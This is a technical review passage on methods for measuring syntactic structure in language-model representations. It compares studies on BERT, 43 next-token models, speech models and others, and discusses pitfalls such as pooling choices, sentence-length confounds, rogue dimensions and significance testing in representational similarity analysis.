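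Jalouzot and colleagues call this a hierarchical organisation, but unequal feature weights can produce this kind of nesting even if BERT doesn't store features in a tree. The four sentences about dogs would lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 4 and 3. If the shorter side were 0.5, they would look like two clusters, one per tense, each containing a singular and a plural sentence. The picture therefore confirms the features' order of importance but adds no evidence of a deeper hierarchy. Unequal weights also explain why the nesting by attachment site appears only from layer 5, where that feature begins to matter.

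The study also fitted a separate model to each of BERT's 768 units, the individual numbers in a sentence vector, and grouped the units by which features were most important in predicting them. In a short 2025 version, Jalouzot and colleagues report six groups in layer 5, each with a different main feature. The main feature was clause type in the largest group, which had 258 units, and tense in the next largest, which had 136. This seems to conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that individual neurons don't divide neatly into syntactic and semantic ones. However, the 2024 version had scaled each unit's importances by how well the features predicted that unit, so a unit with a poor fit could look as specialised as one with a good fit. Sentences of two or three words also contain few other properties for a unit to respond to.

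### The claim of fewer false positives

Jalouzot and colleagues argue that MLEMs are less prone to false positives than trained decoders, or probes. To compare the two methods, they trained linear classifiers on the same vectors to predict the leading features in each layer. The classifiers were almost perfect in every layer, including the early ones, where attachment site had hardly any importance in the MLEM. In the 2025 version, they present this as an example of the risk of false positives in decoding.

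The comparison shows that decoding accuracy can't reveal where a feature begins to organise the vectors. Attachment site depends on where "who" stands, so the early vectors probably do contain enough information to identify it, and decoding it from them is not an error. The MLEM result differs because the method tests only whether that information affects the distances.

Counting false positives requires a feature that the network is known not to encode. One could construct an artificial network whose vectors depend only on sentence length, generate sentences in which tense is correlated with length, and check how often each method attributes a role to tense. An MLEM that included length should do well, because the fit would assign the effect to length. If length were left out, the MLEM could mistakenly attribute the effect to tense, as a probe could.

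A feature's low importance in an MLEM is not evidence that the language model lacks it. Jalouzot and colleagues point out in the 2026 version that a small, local mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if the feature has little importance for the layer as a whole.

### Forty-three models compared

In the first version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues (2024) compared BERT, GPT-2 and Mamba. With so few models, a difference between two architectures could equally be a difference in training data, size or training task. The 2026 version covers 43 models from 10 families, with between about 100 million and 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned to predict the next token:

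| Architecture | Families | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, OLMo-2, Llama-3.2, Ministral-3, Qwen3 | 28 |
| State-space model | Mamba, Mamba-2 | 10 |
| Recurrent network | RWKV-7 | 5 |

Like a recurrent network, a state-space model processes text from left to right and carries forward a fixed-size summary, but its update rule allows faster training.

Jalouzot and colleagues used about 7,700 relative-clause sentences with 12 linguistic features, and took the hidden state of the final full stop as the sentence vector. They also tried concatenating all the tokens, but rejected this because the distances then depended more on specific words than on those features. DeepSeek-V3's similarity scores also came from concatenated tokens, so this result supports the suspicion that shared words raised some of them.

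On held-out sentences, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. In many models, attachment site and relative clause type also mattered most in the middle layers. The scores in the first layers are low partly because the token used is the final full stop, which is the same in every sentence, and its vector has had little opportunity to take in information from the other words.

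These correlations can't be compared with the much lower 0.32 between BERT-large and the tree kernel, because the MLEM has fitted weights, the sentences are highly uniform, and most of the 12 features describe individual words.

### What predicts similarity between models

Jalouzot and colleagues call each layer's list of 12 importances its linguistic signature. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they used dynamic time warping, which matches the layers of two models in order but lets one layer correspond to several. They then fitted a second MLEM, with models in place of sentences and properties such as size and release date in place of grammatical features.

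Release date was the best predictor of how similar two models' signatures were, followed by family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers were weaker predictors, and architecture class added little. Release date stands in for everything that changed as developers improved their methods, including training data and design details.

In one comparison, a transformer layer resembled a layer of a state-space model more than it resembled a layer of another transformer. Relative clause type was the most important feature in layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, and layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a state-space model, and sentences formed clear clusters by clause type in both. In layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer in size to Pythia-6.9B than Mamba-790M is, clause type had little importance and the clusters were weak. In another comparison, the verb ("see" or "like") was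 much more important in a layer of Qwen3-4B than in layers of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba2-780M. Jalouzot and colleagues chose these layers because they were the closest and farthest matches, so the layers are not typical.

They may also have more in common than their architecture suggests. Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2 were all trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in many languages.

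Plain RSA between layers of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia also showed that models from one family develop similarly, but it couldn't identify the features responsible. The signatures also showed that the last layers of many models were close to the first. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that this is because a model must turn its vectors back into predictions about words. A simpler explanation is that the features predict distances poorly in both the first and last layers. The importances in those layers would then all be small, so their signatures would be close whatever the layers encode.

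### Recurrent networks and transformers

Given this result, a difference between one recurrent network and one transformer can't safely be attributed to their architectures. InferSent and BERT-large, for example, also differ in size, training task and training data. In the 2026 study, such differences between models mattered more than architecture class.

However, the study can't show that architecture is unimportant. Each family has only one architecture, so any two models with different architectures also belong to different families, and the family feature can account for part of any effect of architecture. The 43 models form 903 pairs, but all the evidence on recurrent networks comes from a single family. RWKV-7 is a modern design, so the result may not hold for older recurrent networks such as LSTMs. A cleaner test would train models of the same size but different architectures on the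 same text.

The choice of models also affects the conclusions about size and family. Jalouzot and colleagues left out the three smallest Pythia models, where size seems to have mattered most, because their MLEMs fitted poorly and did not reliably detect the two clause features. They also left out Pythia-2.8B, whose importances did not match those of its neighbours, because they suspected a damaged file or failed training. They may be right, but removing a model that differs from its family makes families look more consistent.

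### What twelve features leave out

Only two of the 12 features, attachment site and relative clause type, describe how clauses fit together. Nine give the number, gender and frequency of the three nouns, and one records the verb. The features don't cover tense, questions, passives, prepositional phrases or clauses inside other embedded clauses, so two models with the same signature could treat passives differently.

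Even at the best layers, where the Spearman correlation reaches 0.7, the features also leave about half of the variation in distance ranks unexplained (0.7² = 0.49). Some of this may come from the meanings of the nouns, since "queen" and "girl" differ in more than frequency, and some from grammatical distinctions that the features don't cover.

Adding features is hard because each new one has to vary independently of the others. A feature for the passive, for example, would again coincide with the words "was" and "by". The relative-clause set avoids this by using only four structures.

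## At which layers does syntax appear?

Studies differ on which layers encode syntax, though researchers often expect to find it in the middle ones. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, found surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. Kelly, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Which Sentence Embeddings and Which Layers Encode Syntactic Structure?*, found that the best layer differed between two constructions in the same network. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports its strongest result in early layers.

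| Study | Model (number of layers) | Sentence vector | Hypothesis | Where the score is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrupała and Alishahi | BERT-large (24) | – | Tree kernel | Layers 15 to 22 |
| Jalouzot and colleagues | BERT (12) | First-token marker | Attachment site of a relative clause | Sharp rise at layer 5 |
| Kelly and colleagues | BERT (12) | Average of tokens | Two dative constructions | Layer 4 for one, layer 7 for the other |
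| *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* | 43 models | Final full stop | 12 features of relative-clause sentences | Middle layers |
| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 (61) | Last six tokens, joined or averaged | Same part-of-speech template | No clear peak |
| *Wave to Syntax* | Speech models (12 or 24) | Average over time | Tree kernel and tree depth | Middle layers; middle to deep for tree depth |
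| *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* | Six language models | None; single units | Rhythm of phrases and sentences | Early, middle or late, depending on the model |
| *StructLens* | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen2.5 7B (28) | None; every token separately | Neighbouring tokens linked in a tree | About halfway |
| *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* | BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma, Llama | None; every token separately | Function word or content word | Early layers |

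"Middle" is a loose term here, since layer 4 of 12 is a third of the way through BERT and layer 22 of 24 is more than nine tenths of the way through BERT-large. Relative depth is a fairer measure than layer number, but it doesn't make all models comparable. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, models of different sizes from the same family tended to peak at a similar relative depth, but that depth differed between families.

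### Parse trees and speech models

*Wave to Syntax* applies Chrupała and Alishahi's regression on anchor sentences to networks that process speech. Wav2vec2 and HuBERT learned from audio alone, by identifying masked stretches. FaST-VGS learned to match spoken captions with pictures, and FaST-VGS+ learned both tasks. The recordings were about 24,600 utterances from audiobooks and 27,500 spoken captions. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over time and predicted similarities between delexicalised trees, with λ = 0.5. They also fitted a simpler regression to predict the depth of each tree.

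The speech models scored highest in the middle layers on the tree kernel, and in the middle to deep layers on tree depth. BERT, which read the text, scored higher overall and varied less between layers. But the middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT on the tree kernel, and a large wav2vec2 trained further to transcribe speech had the highest score. It was also trained on much more transcribed speech than the smaller one, so its size may not be the only reason for its score.

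The researchers compared these scores with a bag-of-words baseline and concluded that most of the syntactic information in the speech models is tied to particular words. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which is built from written text and contains every word exactly, while the speech models have to recognise the words from sound. A speech model could therefore represent some phrase structure and still score below the baseline because it misses words.

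Averaging over time also puts the networks at a disadvantage. Tree depth depends partly on sentence length, which can be calculated from a bag of words but may be lost in an average. When the researchers added the number of words to the averaged activations, predictions of tree depth from the middle layers improved and beat those from the bag of words. So at least part of the networks' apparent weakness came from averaging. As with the text models, though, a network can beat the bag of words without representing phrases.

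In the models trained on audio alone, the scores fell in the last layers to about the level of the first layer. Further training on transcription made this fall smaller. FaST-VGS, which started from wav2vec2's weights except in its last four layers, showed no fall, while FaST-VGS+, which also kept wav2vec2's original task, had a curve much like wav2vec2's. Because these networks have similar architectures, the drop probably comes from the training task. A network trained to reconstruct audio needs little syntactic information in its last layers. The drop in BERT-large's last layer may have a similar cause, since that layer is used to predict words, but the speech results can't confirm this.

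### Two dative constructions in BERT

English has two ways to describe giving or sending something:

- Prepositional: "The sailor mailed a letter to his sweetheart."
- Double-object: "The sailor mailed his sweetheart a letter."

Kelly and colleagues asked 298 people to complete sentences such as "The young mother gave the car…" and collected 2,441 prepositional sentences, 2,607 double-object sentences and 1,816 of other kinds. For each construction, they compared the average cosine similarity between two of its sentences with the average similarity between one of its sentences and any other sentence. They divided the difference by a measure of how much the similarities vary to get a score. A score of 0 means that sentences with the same construction are no closer together than sentences with different ones. This method works much like RSA with a syntactic matrix of zeros and ones.

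The table compares averaged BERT layers with simpler sentence vectors. In one of these, each word has a random vector whose numbers are reordered according to the word's relative position, so the sum of these vectors preserves word order.

| Sentence vector | Prepositional | Double-object |
|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors, added up | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Random word vectors with relative position | 1.03 | 0.25 |
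| GloVe vectors, added up | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.86 | – |
| BERT, layer 7 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

Layer 4 was best for prepositional sentences, with layer 7 almost as good, and layer 7 was best for double-object sentences. The more important difference between the two sentence types is how much BERT improves on simpler vectors. For prepositional sentences, GloVe vectors come close to BERT without any information about word order, and random vectors with relative position beat every layer. This is probably because "to" occurs in every prepositional sentence but in only 6% of the double-object ones. A trained classifier using those random vectors identified prepositional sentences with 100% accuracy. Double-object sentences have no such word, and BERT's middle layers are clearly better for them than GloVe or the random vectors.

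Kelly and colleagues also tested active and passive sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, but only with layer 7, which they had chosen for its results on datives. A classifier correctly labeled 85% of the active and 87% of the passive sentences, compared with 73% and 69% when it used random vectors with relative position. So BERT's layer 7 contains more information about the passive than words and their positions provide, but another layer could contain more.

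### Units that follow the rhythm of a sentence

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* adapts a method from brain research. The researchers joined many four-word sentences, such as "fat rat sensed fear" and "top chefs cook steak", into one long text. They recorded the activation of individual units in a model at each word, treating the words as if they arrived at four per second. A pattern that repeats with every sentence has a frequency of 1 Hz, and one that repeats with every two-word phrase, 2 Hz. They classified units as sentence units or phrase units if their responses at these frequencies were unusually strong compared with a version in which the words were shuffled within sentences.

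In the Chinese version of the test, these units were most common in the middle layers of GPT-2, the early layers of Gemma and the late layers of Llama and GLM-4. Their share of a layer peaked at 27% in Gemma and 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

Units of this kind do not need to represent phrases or sentences. Consider three hypothetical units that respond only to one position or part of speech:

| Unit responds to | fat | rat | sensed | fear | Strong frequencies |
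|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 Hz and 2 Hz |
| Verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 Hz and 2 Hz |
| Nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 Hz |

The first two units respond once per sentence, but any short pulse that repeats at 1 Hz also produces a peak at 2 Hz. This could help explain why the numbers of sentence and phrase units rise and fall together across layers, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99. Shuffling the words doesn't separate parts of speech from syntax either, because it destroys the regular order of both.

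The same problem affects the test on more natural text. In eight-word sentences, the researchers found peaks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 Hz and attributed the higher ones to phrases of various lengths. All four are exact multiples of 0.5 Hz, the rate at which eight-word sentences repeat. Nine-word sentences repeat at 0.44 Hz, and their peaks were at multiples of that rate. The layer differences between models may be real, but they could reflect where the models register parts of speech or sentence boundaries.

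The study also uses RSA, but to compare models with brains, not with parse trees. The researchers divided the sentence, phrase and shuffled material into six conditions and computed how similar a unit's frequency responses were between conditions. They averaged these similarities over each layer and did the same for electrodes in the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. With six conditions, each matrix has only 15 distances. The reported score is the average correlation for the 100 electrode channels that best match a layer. For the left hemisphere on the sentence material, it ranges from 0.51 to 0.65.

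Choosing the best channels inflates that score. The correlation between two unrelated sets of 15 distances has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the best 100 of 1,000 unrelated channels would have an average correlation of about 0.47. The scores are also averages over all of a model's layers, so they don't show which layers resemble the brain most.

### Trees built from a model's own distances

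*StructLens* builds trees from a model's own hidden states, whereas the other methods test whether a model matches a linguist's tree. It produces one tree per layer by linking every token to the earlier token with the closest hidden state. It then measures the share of connected fragments of the tree that cover an unbroken stretch of text. With four-token fragments, a chain of seven tokens that each attach to the one before scores 1. If the last six all attach to the first, the score is 1/20.

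In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose until about halfway through the network and then fell. Shuffling the tokens lowered the score, so the pattern depends on natural word order. In checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, short fragments spread through the text fairly early in training, but five-token fragments in the middle layers became much more common only after about 500,000 training steps.

This middle-layer peak shows that neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, not that the model groups them as a parser would. In one prompt, "The following are multiple choice questions about college" formed a single chain in most of Llama's layers from 4 to 16. A correct parse can even score lower than a simple chain. The dependency tree for "The dog chased the cat" scores 2/3, because only two of its three possible three-word fragments are unbroken stretches of the sentence. StructLens also could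 not produce that tree. It would have to link the second "the" to the wrong word, because the right one, "cat", comes later, so at most three of the four links could be right.

The method is more useful for comparing layers with each other. The researchers counted the links that differ between two layers' trees and found groups of consecutive layers with similar trees. For one multiple-choice question, Llama's layers fell into three groups: 0 to 3, 4 to 17 and 18 to 32, where layer 0 is the input. In the first group, links often joined repeated words, such as one "Philadelphia" to the next in a set of news stories. Llama began to predict an answer letter at layer 18, the start of the third group. Tree edit distance did not show these groups as clearly, perhaps because it handles moved subtrees poorly.

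### How pooling shapes a layer curve

The way a researcher combines tokens into one sentence vector, known as pooling, limits what the vector can contain before the network has done any processing:

| Sentence vector | What it contains at the input |
|---|---|
| First-token marker | The same numbers for every sentence |
| Final full stop | The same numbers for every sentence, except for its position in some models |
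| Average of all tokens | Which words occur, but not their order |
| Tokens joined end to end | The words and their order |

A curve based on the marker or the full stop has to start near zero, so part of its rise towards the middle layers would occur regardless of what the network learns about syntax. A curve based on the average of the token vectors starts at the level of a bag of words, while joined token vectors can score well from the first layer.

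This fits the contrast between the 43 models, where the sentence vector came from the final full stop, and DeepSeek-V3, where it came from the last six tokens. But studies that varied only the pooling support it less. In DeepSeek-V3, averaging the tokens or using only the last one weakened the signal without producing a clear peak, and Acevedo and colleagues found that joining three tokens instead of six barely changed the curve. However, their templates contain no punctuation, so the last token was an ordinary word that already differed between sentences at the input. The last-token tests therefore don't show what would happen with a full stop.

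*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) predicted brain activity, rather than syntax, from each layer, once with averaged tokens and once with the last token. The middle layers were usually the most predictive. A middle-layer peak can therefore still appear when tokens are averaged, at least for brain responses.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest why averaging weakens syntax but strengthens meaning. Syntax may depend mostly on differences between neighbouring tokens, which an average removes, while meaning may change more slowly over a sentence. They propose to test this by separating fast and slow changes in activity from token to token.

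### Words, distances and trained weights

These studies differ in more than pooling. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers have measured layers in very different ways, from probe accuracy to the similarity of two layers' matrices, and it uses a single extraction procedure for all its models and tasks. When studies don't share a procedure, the best evidence comes from comparisons within one study.

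Those comparisons suggest that the layer at which syntax appears depends heavily on the hypothesis being tested, particularly on whether a few words can reveal the structure. In Jalouzot and colleagues' study, which used the same model and pooling throughout, clause type mattered in every layer of BERT, but attachment site, which no single word reveals, mattered only from layer 5. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the construction marked by "to" was clearest at layer 4, and the unmarked one at layer 7. Two constructions are not much evidence, but the difference is in the expected direction.

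*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* may reflect an extreme case of this. It measures how strongly tokens repel others in a layer's geometry, and finds correlations of up to 0.8 with whether a token is a function word or a content word. The correlation is highest in early layers, which the researchers connect with early processing of syntax. But the word alone is usually enough to tell which type it is, so a model needs little context. At the other extreme, Jawahar and colleagues found that BERT needs deeper layers to link a subject to a distant verb. "Syntax" can therefore appear early or late in the same network, depending on how much of the sentence the model has to combine for the task.

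Trained weights can also make scores differ less between layers. Jalouzot and colleagues' classifiers are direct evidence of this, since they recovered attachment site even from the early layers of the same vectors. The effect may help explain why BERT's scores varied little between layers in *Wave to Syntax*, which used a trained regression to predict tree similarities, while plain RSA found a large drop in BERT-large's last layer. However, those two studies also used different sentences and versions of BERT.

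The choice between nearest neighbours and a correlation over all distances could have a similar effect. A neighbour score can be high as soon as an early layer clusters sentences by template, however the clusters are arranged. If a middle layer then moved clusters with similar trees closer together, the correlation with a tree kernel would rise to a peak there, but the neighbour score might stay nearly flat across the layers.

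This explanation seems to be untested for syntax. It also can't be the only reason for DeepSeek-V3's flat profile, because the same neighbour measure rose clearly towards the central layers for paraphrases, which shows that it can detect a peak.

The relative-clause sentences could test several of these explanations together. Because all four structures can use the same nine words, a researcher could join the token vectors, average them or use only the vector of the final full stop, without changing the sentences. At the input, the averages would be identical for all four structures, but the joined vectors would already differ with the position of "who". Computing both a neighbour score and a correlation from each version, at every layer of one model, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

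## When does a correlation with a syntactic matrix mislead?

A correlation with a syntactic matrix can come from sentence length or from a few very large numbers in the vectors rather than from syntax. It can also be close to zero even when the model encodes the structure perfectly.

### Two million pairs from two thousand sentences

The 2,002 English sentences in Chrupała and Alishahi's study form 2,003,001 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. If a network gives one sentence an odd vector, perhaps because of a rare name, its distances to the other 2,001 sentences all change together. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so any correlation above about 0.0014 would count as significant at the 5% level.

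The usual remedy is the Mantel test, a permutation test that shuffles the sentence labels. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of the syntactic matrix in the same way, so that each sentence is paired with another sentence's tree. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a brain study, uses 10,000 shuffles. If b out of N shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original, the p-value is (b + 1) / (N + 1).

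Shuffling the matrix's labels preserves the links between distances that involve the same sentence. Those links are the reason for using the test, so it would be a mistake to shuffle individual cells, which would break them.

The test needs enough sentences. With two actives and two passives, the 24 possible orders of the labels produce only three different syntactic matrices, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3.

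A small p-value here is evidence only that the vectors and trees are related in some way, and sentence length alone could relate them. The test also gives no margin of error and can't show whether one layer matches the trees better than another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) offers a bootstrap for both purposes. It draws a new set of sentences from the original ones with replacement, repeats the analysis, and does this many times. The spread of the results indicates the margin of error. To compare two layers, a researcher computes both correlations on each new set and looks at how much the difference varies.

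Some sentences appear more than once in each new set, and a repeated sentence forms a pair with itself, at distance 0 in both matrices. These pairs would raise the correlation, so Schütt leaves them out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. On average they make up 1/n of the pairs, or 5% for 20 sentences and 0.05% for 2,002.

### What it takes to generalise to new sentences

The bootstrap supports conclusions about new sentences only if the original sentences are like a random sample from some population. Sentences from the same article share a topic and a style, so it is safer to resample whole articles. If the sentences were generated from templates, a researcher who wants to generalise to other structures has to resample the templates, and four structures are too few for that.

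If the hypothesis has fitted weights, as in a metric-learning encoding model, the researcher also has to test it on new sentences, not just new pairs. A pair with one sentence from the fitting set and one from the test set can't be used for either fitting or testing. With five test sets, only about a fifth of all pairs ever count towards the score.

A claim about a type of model, such as BERT in general, also requires several training runs, which serve the same purpose as subjects in a brain study. Schütt shows that simply resampling subjects and stimuli together counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the margins of error too wide. Schütt also gives a correction.

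### Hypotheses with many ties

The choice of coefficient can favour a crude hypothesis over a detailed one. Suppose four model distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A matrix of zeros and ones predicts 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a graded matrix predicts 1, 2, 4 and 3. Spearman's coefficient is 0.89 for the zero-one matrix and 0.80 for the graded one, although the graded matrix puts more pairs of distances in the right order.

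Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A for such comparisons. It is the number of pairs of distances that the hypothesis orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. The crude hypothesis orders four of the six pairs correctly and leaves the other two tied. The graded one orders five correctly and one wrongly. Both therefore score 4/6 = 0.67, so the crude hypothesis gets no advantage from its ties.

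### Sentence length and tree size

Take four sentences of increasing length, with trees that have only phrase and part-of-speech labels:

| Sentence | Words | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs sleep | 2 | 5 |
| The dog slept | 3 | 6 |
| The dog chased the cat | 5 | 9 |
| The small dog chased the black cat | 7 | 11 |

Inserting nodes turns each tree into the next, so the edit distance between any two is the difference in their number of nodes. Suppose a network records only the number of words. Its six distances are the differences in length, and their Pearson correlation with the edit distances is 0.98. Dividing each edit distance by the combined number of nodes minus 2, as CASSIM does, lowers the correlation only to 0.93.

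With a tree kernel, the combined length of two sentences may affect the distance between them more than their difference in length does, because two long sentences tend to be far apart even if they are equally long. A model's vectors can instead be closer together for long sentences. If token vectors varied independently, averaging more of them would reduce the variation, and two averages of 20 would typically be half as far apart as two averages of five. Length would then lower the correlation with the kernel and could hide a real match.

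The simplest remedy is to use sentences of equal length. If that isn't possible, a partial correlation can control for length, but it should include both the difference and the sum of the lengths of the two sentences in each pair. A permutation test can also shuffle trees only among sentences of the same length, so that any correlation due to length remains in the shuffled results.

### A few coordinates that dominate the distance

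The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

   cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|)

so a single large coordinate can account for nearly all of it. Using 1 minus Pearson's correlation as the distance doesn't help, since the correlation between the two original vectors is 0.98.

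Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, in four transformers with 768 dimensions each. They calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed 99% of that average.

A dimension with a large but constant value would raise every cosine similarity without much affecting which tokens are close together. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the largest dimensions and correlated the new cosine similarities with the old ones. The table gives the squared correlations.

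| Model | Input layer, one dimension removed | Last layer, one removed | Last layer, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's last layer, then, removing one dimension out of 768 largely changes which tokens count as similar. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

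The rogue dimensions had unusual values mainly for full stops and the first token of the input, which could create another link to sentence length. If a dimension has the value 100 at the full stop and 0 elsewhere, its average is 20 in a five-token sentence and 5 in a 20-token sentence. The distance between two sentences' averaged vectors would then largely measure the difference in their lengths.

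These dimensions affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions to zero, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed. The difference between the effect on the cosine and the effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

There are several ways to reduce their influence:

- Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean over all the vectors and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate varies equally.
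- Another method subtracts the mean vector and removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most.
- Replacing the numbers in each vector with their ranks limits how far any one of them can stand out. Lepori and McCoy's distances between BERT vectors already used ranks. Ranking the distances afterwards doesn't help, because the large coordinates have already shaped them.

When Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between words with human ratings, standardising the vectors worked most consistently. The original vectors matched the ratings poorly in the last layers, but after standardising, those layers did about as well as the middle ones. The fall in BERT-large's correlation with parse trees in its last layer could have a similar cause. This is only a possibility, because the ratings concern word meaning, not syntax, but repeating the parse-tree comparison with standardised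 vectors would test it.

The effect of standardising depends on the model and the sentences. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) correlates sentence similarities before and after standardising. The correlation was 0.65 for Llama 2 on one set of English sentences and at least 0.86 in every other case.

Whitening goes further than standardising because it also removes correlations between coordinates, and it can destroy the information a researcher wants. If there are no more sentences than coordinates, as with 200 sentences and 768 coordinates, full whitening generally puts every pair of sentences at the same distance, so no correlation with a syntactic matrix can be computed. Brain researchers whiten to correct for measurement noise, which a language model doesn't have if it produces the same vectors each time it is given the same sentence.

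### A confound that shapes both sides

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and dogs. They trained a second network on the same images with one added pixel, whose position depended on the kind of object. They placed the pixels for two kinds close together when the first network represented those kinds as similar. The networks' dissimilarity matrices therefore matched, even though the second network could identify the objects from the pixel alone.

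The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel's positions did not follow the first network's distances.

This result required carefully chosen positions, but a later experiment did not. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by category, with those for animate things nearer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and those for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Many features of real objects vary with such categories, so a high score is weak evidence about which feature a network uses.

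Their criticism concerns comparisons between two complex systems, such as a network and a brain. They recommend RSA for testing matrices built from an explicit theory, and a syntactic matrix is one of these. The researcher knows exactly what the syntactic matrix contains, but the network may respond to many properties of a sentence, some of which vary with its tree. For example, sentences with more clauses tend to have more commas. A network that only counted commas could match the trees on edited prose and fail on text without punctuation.

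When the confound is known, regression can reduce its effect. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, studied cases in which two networks look alike because they receive the same inputs. They subtract a multiple of the distances between the inputs:

   K′ = K − αK⁰,  where α = Σ K·K⁰ / Σ (K⁰)²

Here K is the network's matrix, K⁰ is the matrix for the inputs, and the sums run over all pairs. In an example with centered kernel alignment, two image networks with large random changes to their weights had a similarity of 0.99 in the first layer, while a trained network and a further-trained version of it had only 0.95. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair was more similar, as one would expect.

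With RSA, the correction helped only in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether they could use the scores to distinguish 50 pairs of related networks from pairs with random noise in their weights. In the first of eight blocks of layers, the correction raised the share of related pairs they identified from 18% to 100%, and in the second from 0% to 100%. From the third block on, they identified none, with or without the correction.

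For sentences, K⁰ could come from the averaged word vectors at the model's input. Subtracting it from both the model's matrix and the syntactic matrix would work much like a partial correlation. But words such as "because" carry real information about structure, and the correction would remove some of that too. No regression can remove confounds that nobody has measured. For these, Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied material and running experiments that change one property at a time.

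### When a low correlation hides syntax

A distance adds up differences in every coordinate, so a property can be perfectly clear in one coordinate and barely affect the total. Suppose a sentence vector has 768 coordinates. One is 1 for active sentences and −1 for passives, and the other 767 are random with variance 1. With equal numbers of actives and passives, the squared distances correlate at only about 0.03 with the syntactic matrix, even though a probe that uses just the first coordinate would classify every sentence correctly.

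Training can make some features account for more of the variation in a network's representations than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many small networks trained on pairs of tasks and finds that RSA can misrepresent which networks do the same things when this imbalance is present.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether closeness between vectors predicts what they can be used for. They took three vectors for each sentence from BERT and three related models: the average of the token vectors, the vector of the first-token marker and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosine similarity between these vectors on 1,000 English sentences, then trained linear probes on each kind of vector for the 216 tasks in the FlashHolmes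 benchmark. The table compares the averages with the first-token markers.

| Model | Cosine between average and marker | Syntax score, average | Syntax score, marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Low | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.723 | 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.819 | 0.774 |

Electra's two vectors point in almost unrelated directions but do about equally well on syntax, while RoBERTa's are close together but perform very differently. Electra's random token scores only 0.615, even though it is much closer to the average than the marker is.

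Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to recognise 14 patterns of noun, verb and prepositional phrases, singular or plural, in 4,004 generated sentences. When they trained it on Electra's averages and tested it on the markers, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1. So the two kinds of vector must encode these patterns in much the same way. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine similarity doesn't reveal.

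Nastase and Merlo's result is only indirect evidence about RSA, because they compared two vectors of the same sentence, while RSA compares the distances between different sentences. Suppose the averages are (0, 10, 1) for actives and (0, 10, −1) for passives, and the markers are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The average and the marker of any one sentence have a cosine of about 0.01, but actives and passives are 2 apart in both sets. The two sets would be identical under RSA, and a probe trained on one could work on the other. Large coordinates that differ between averages and markers might therefore explain the result for Electra.

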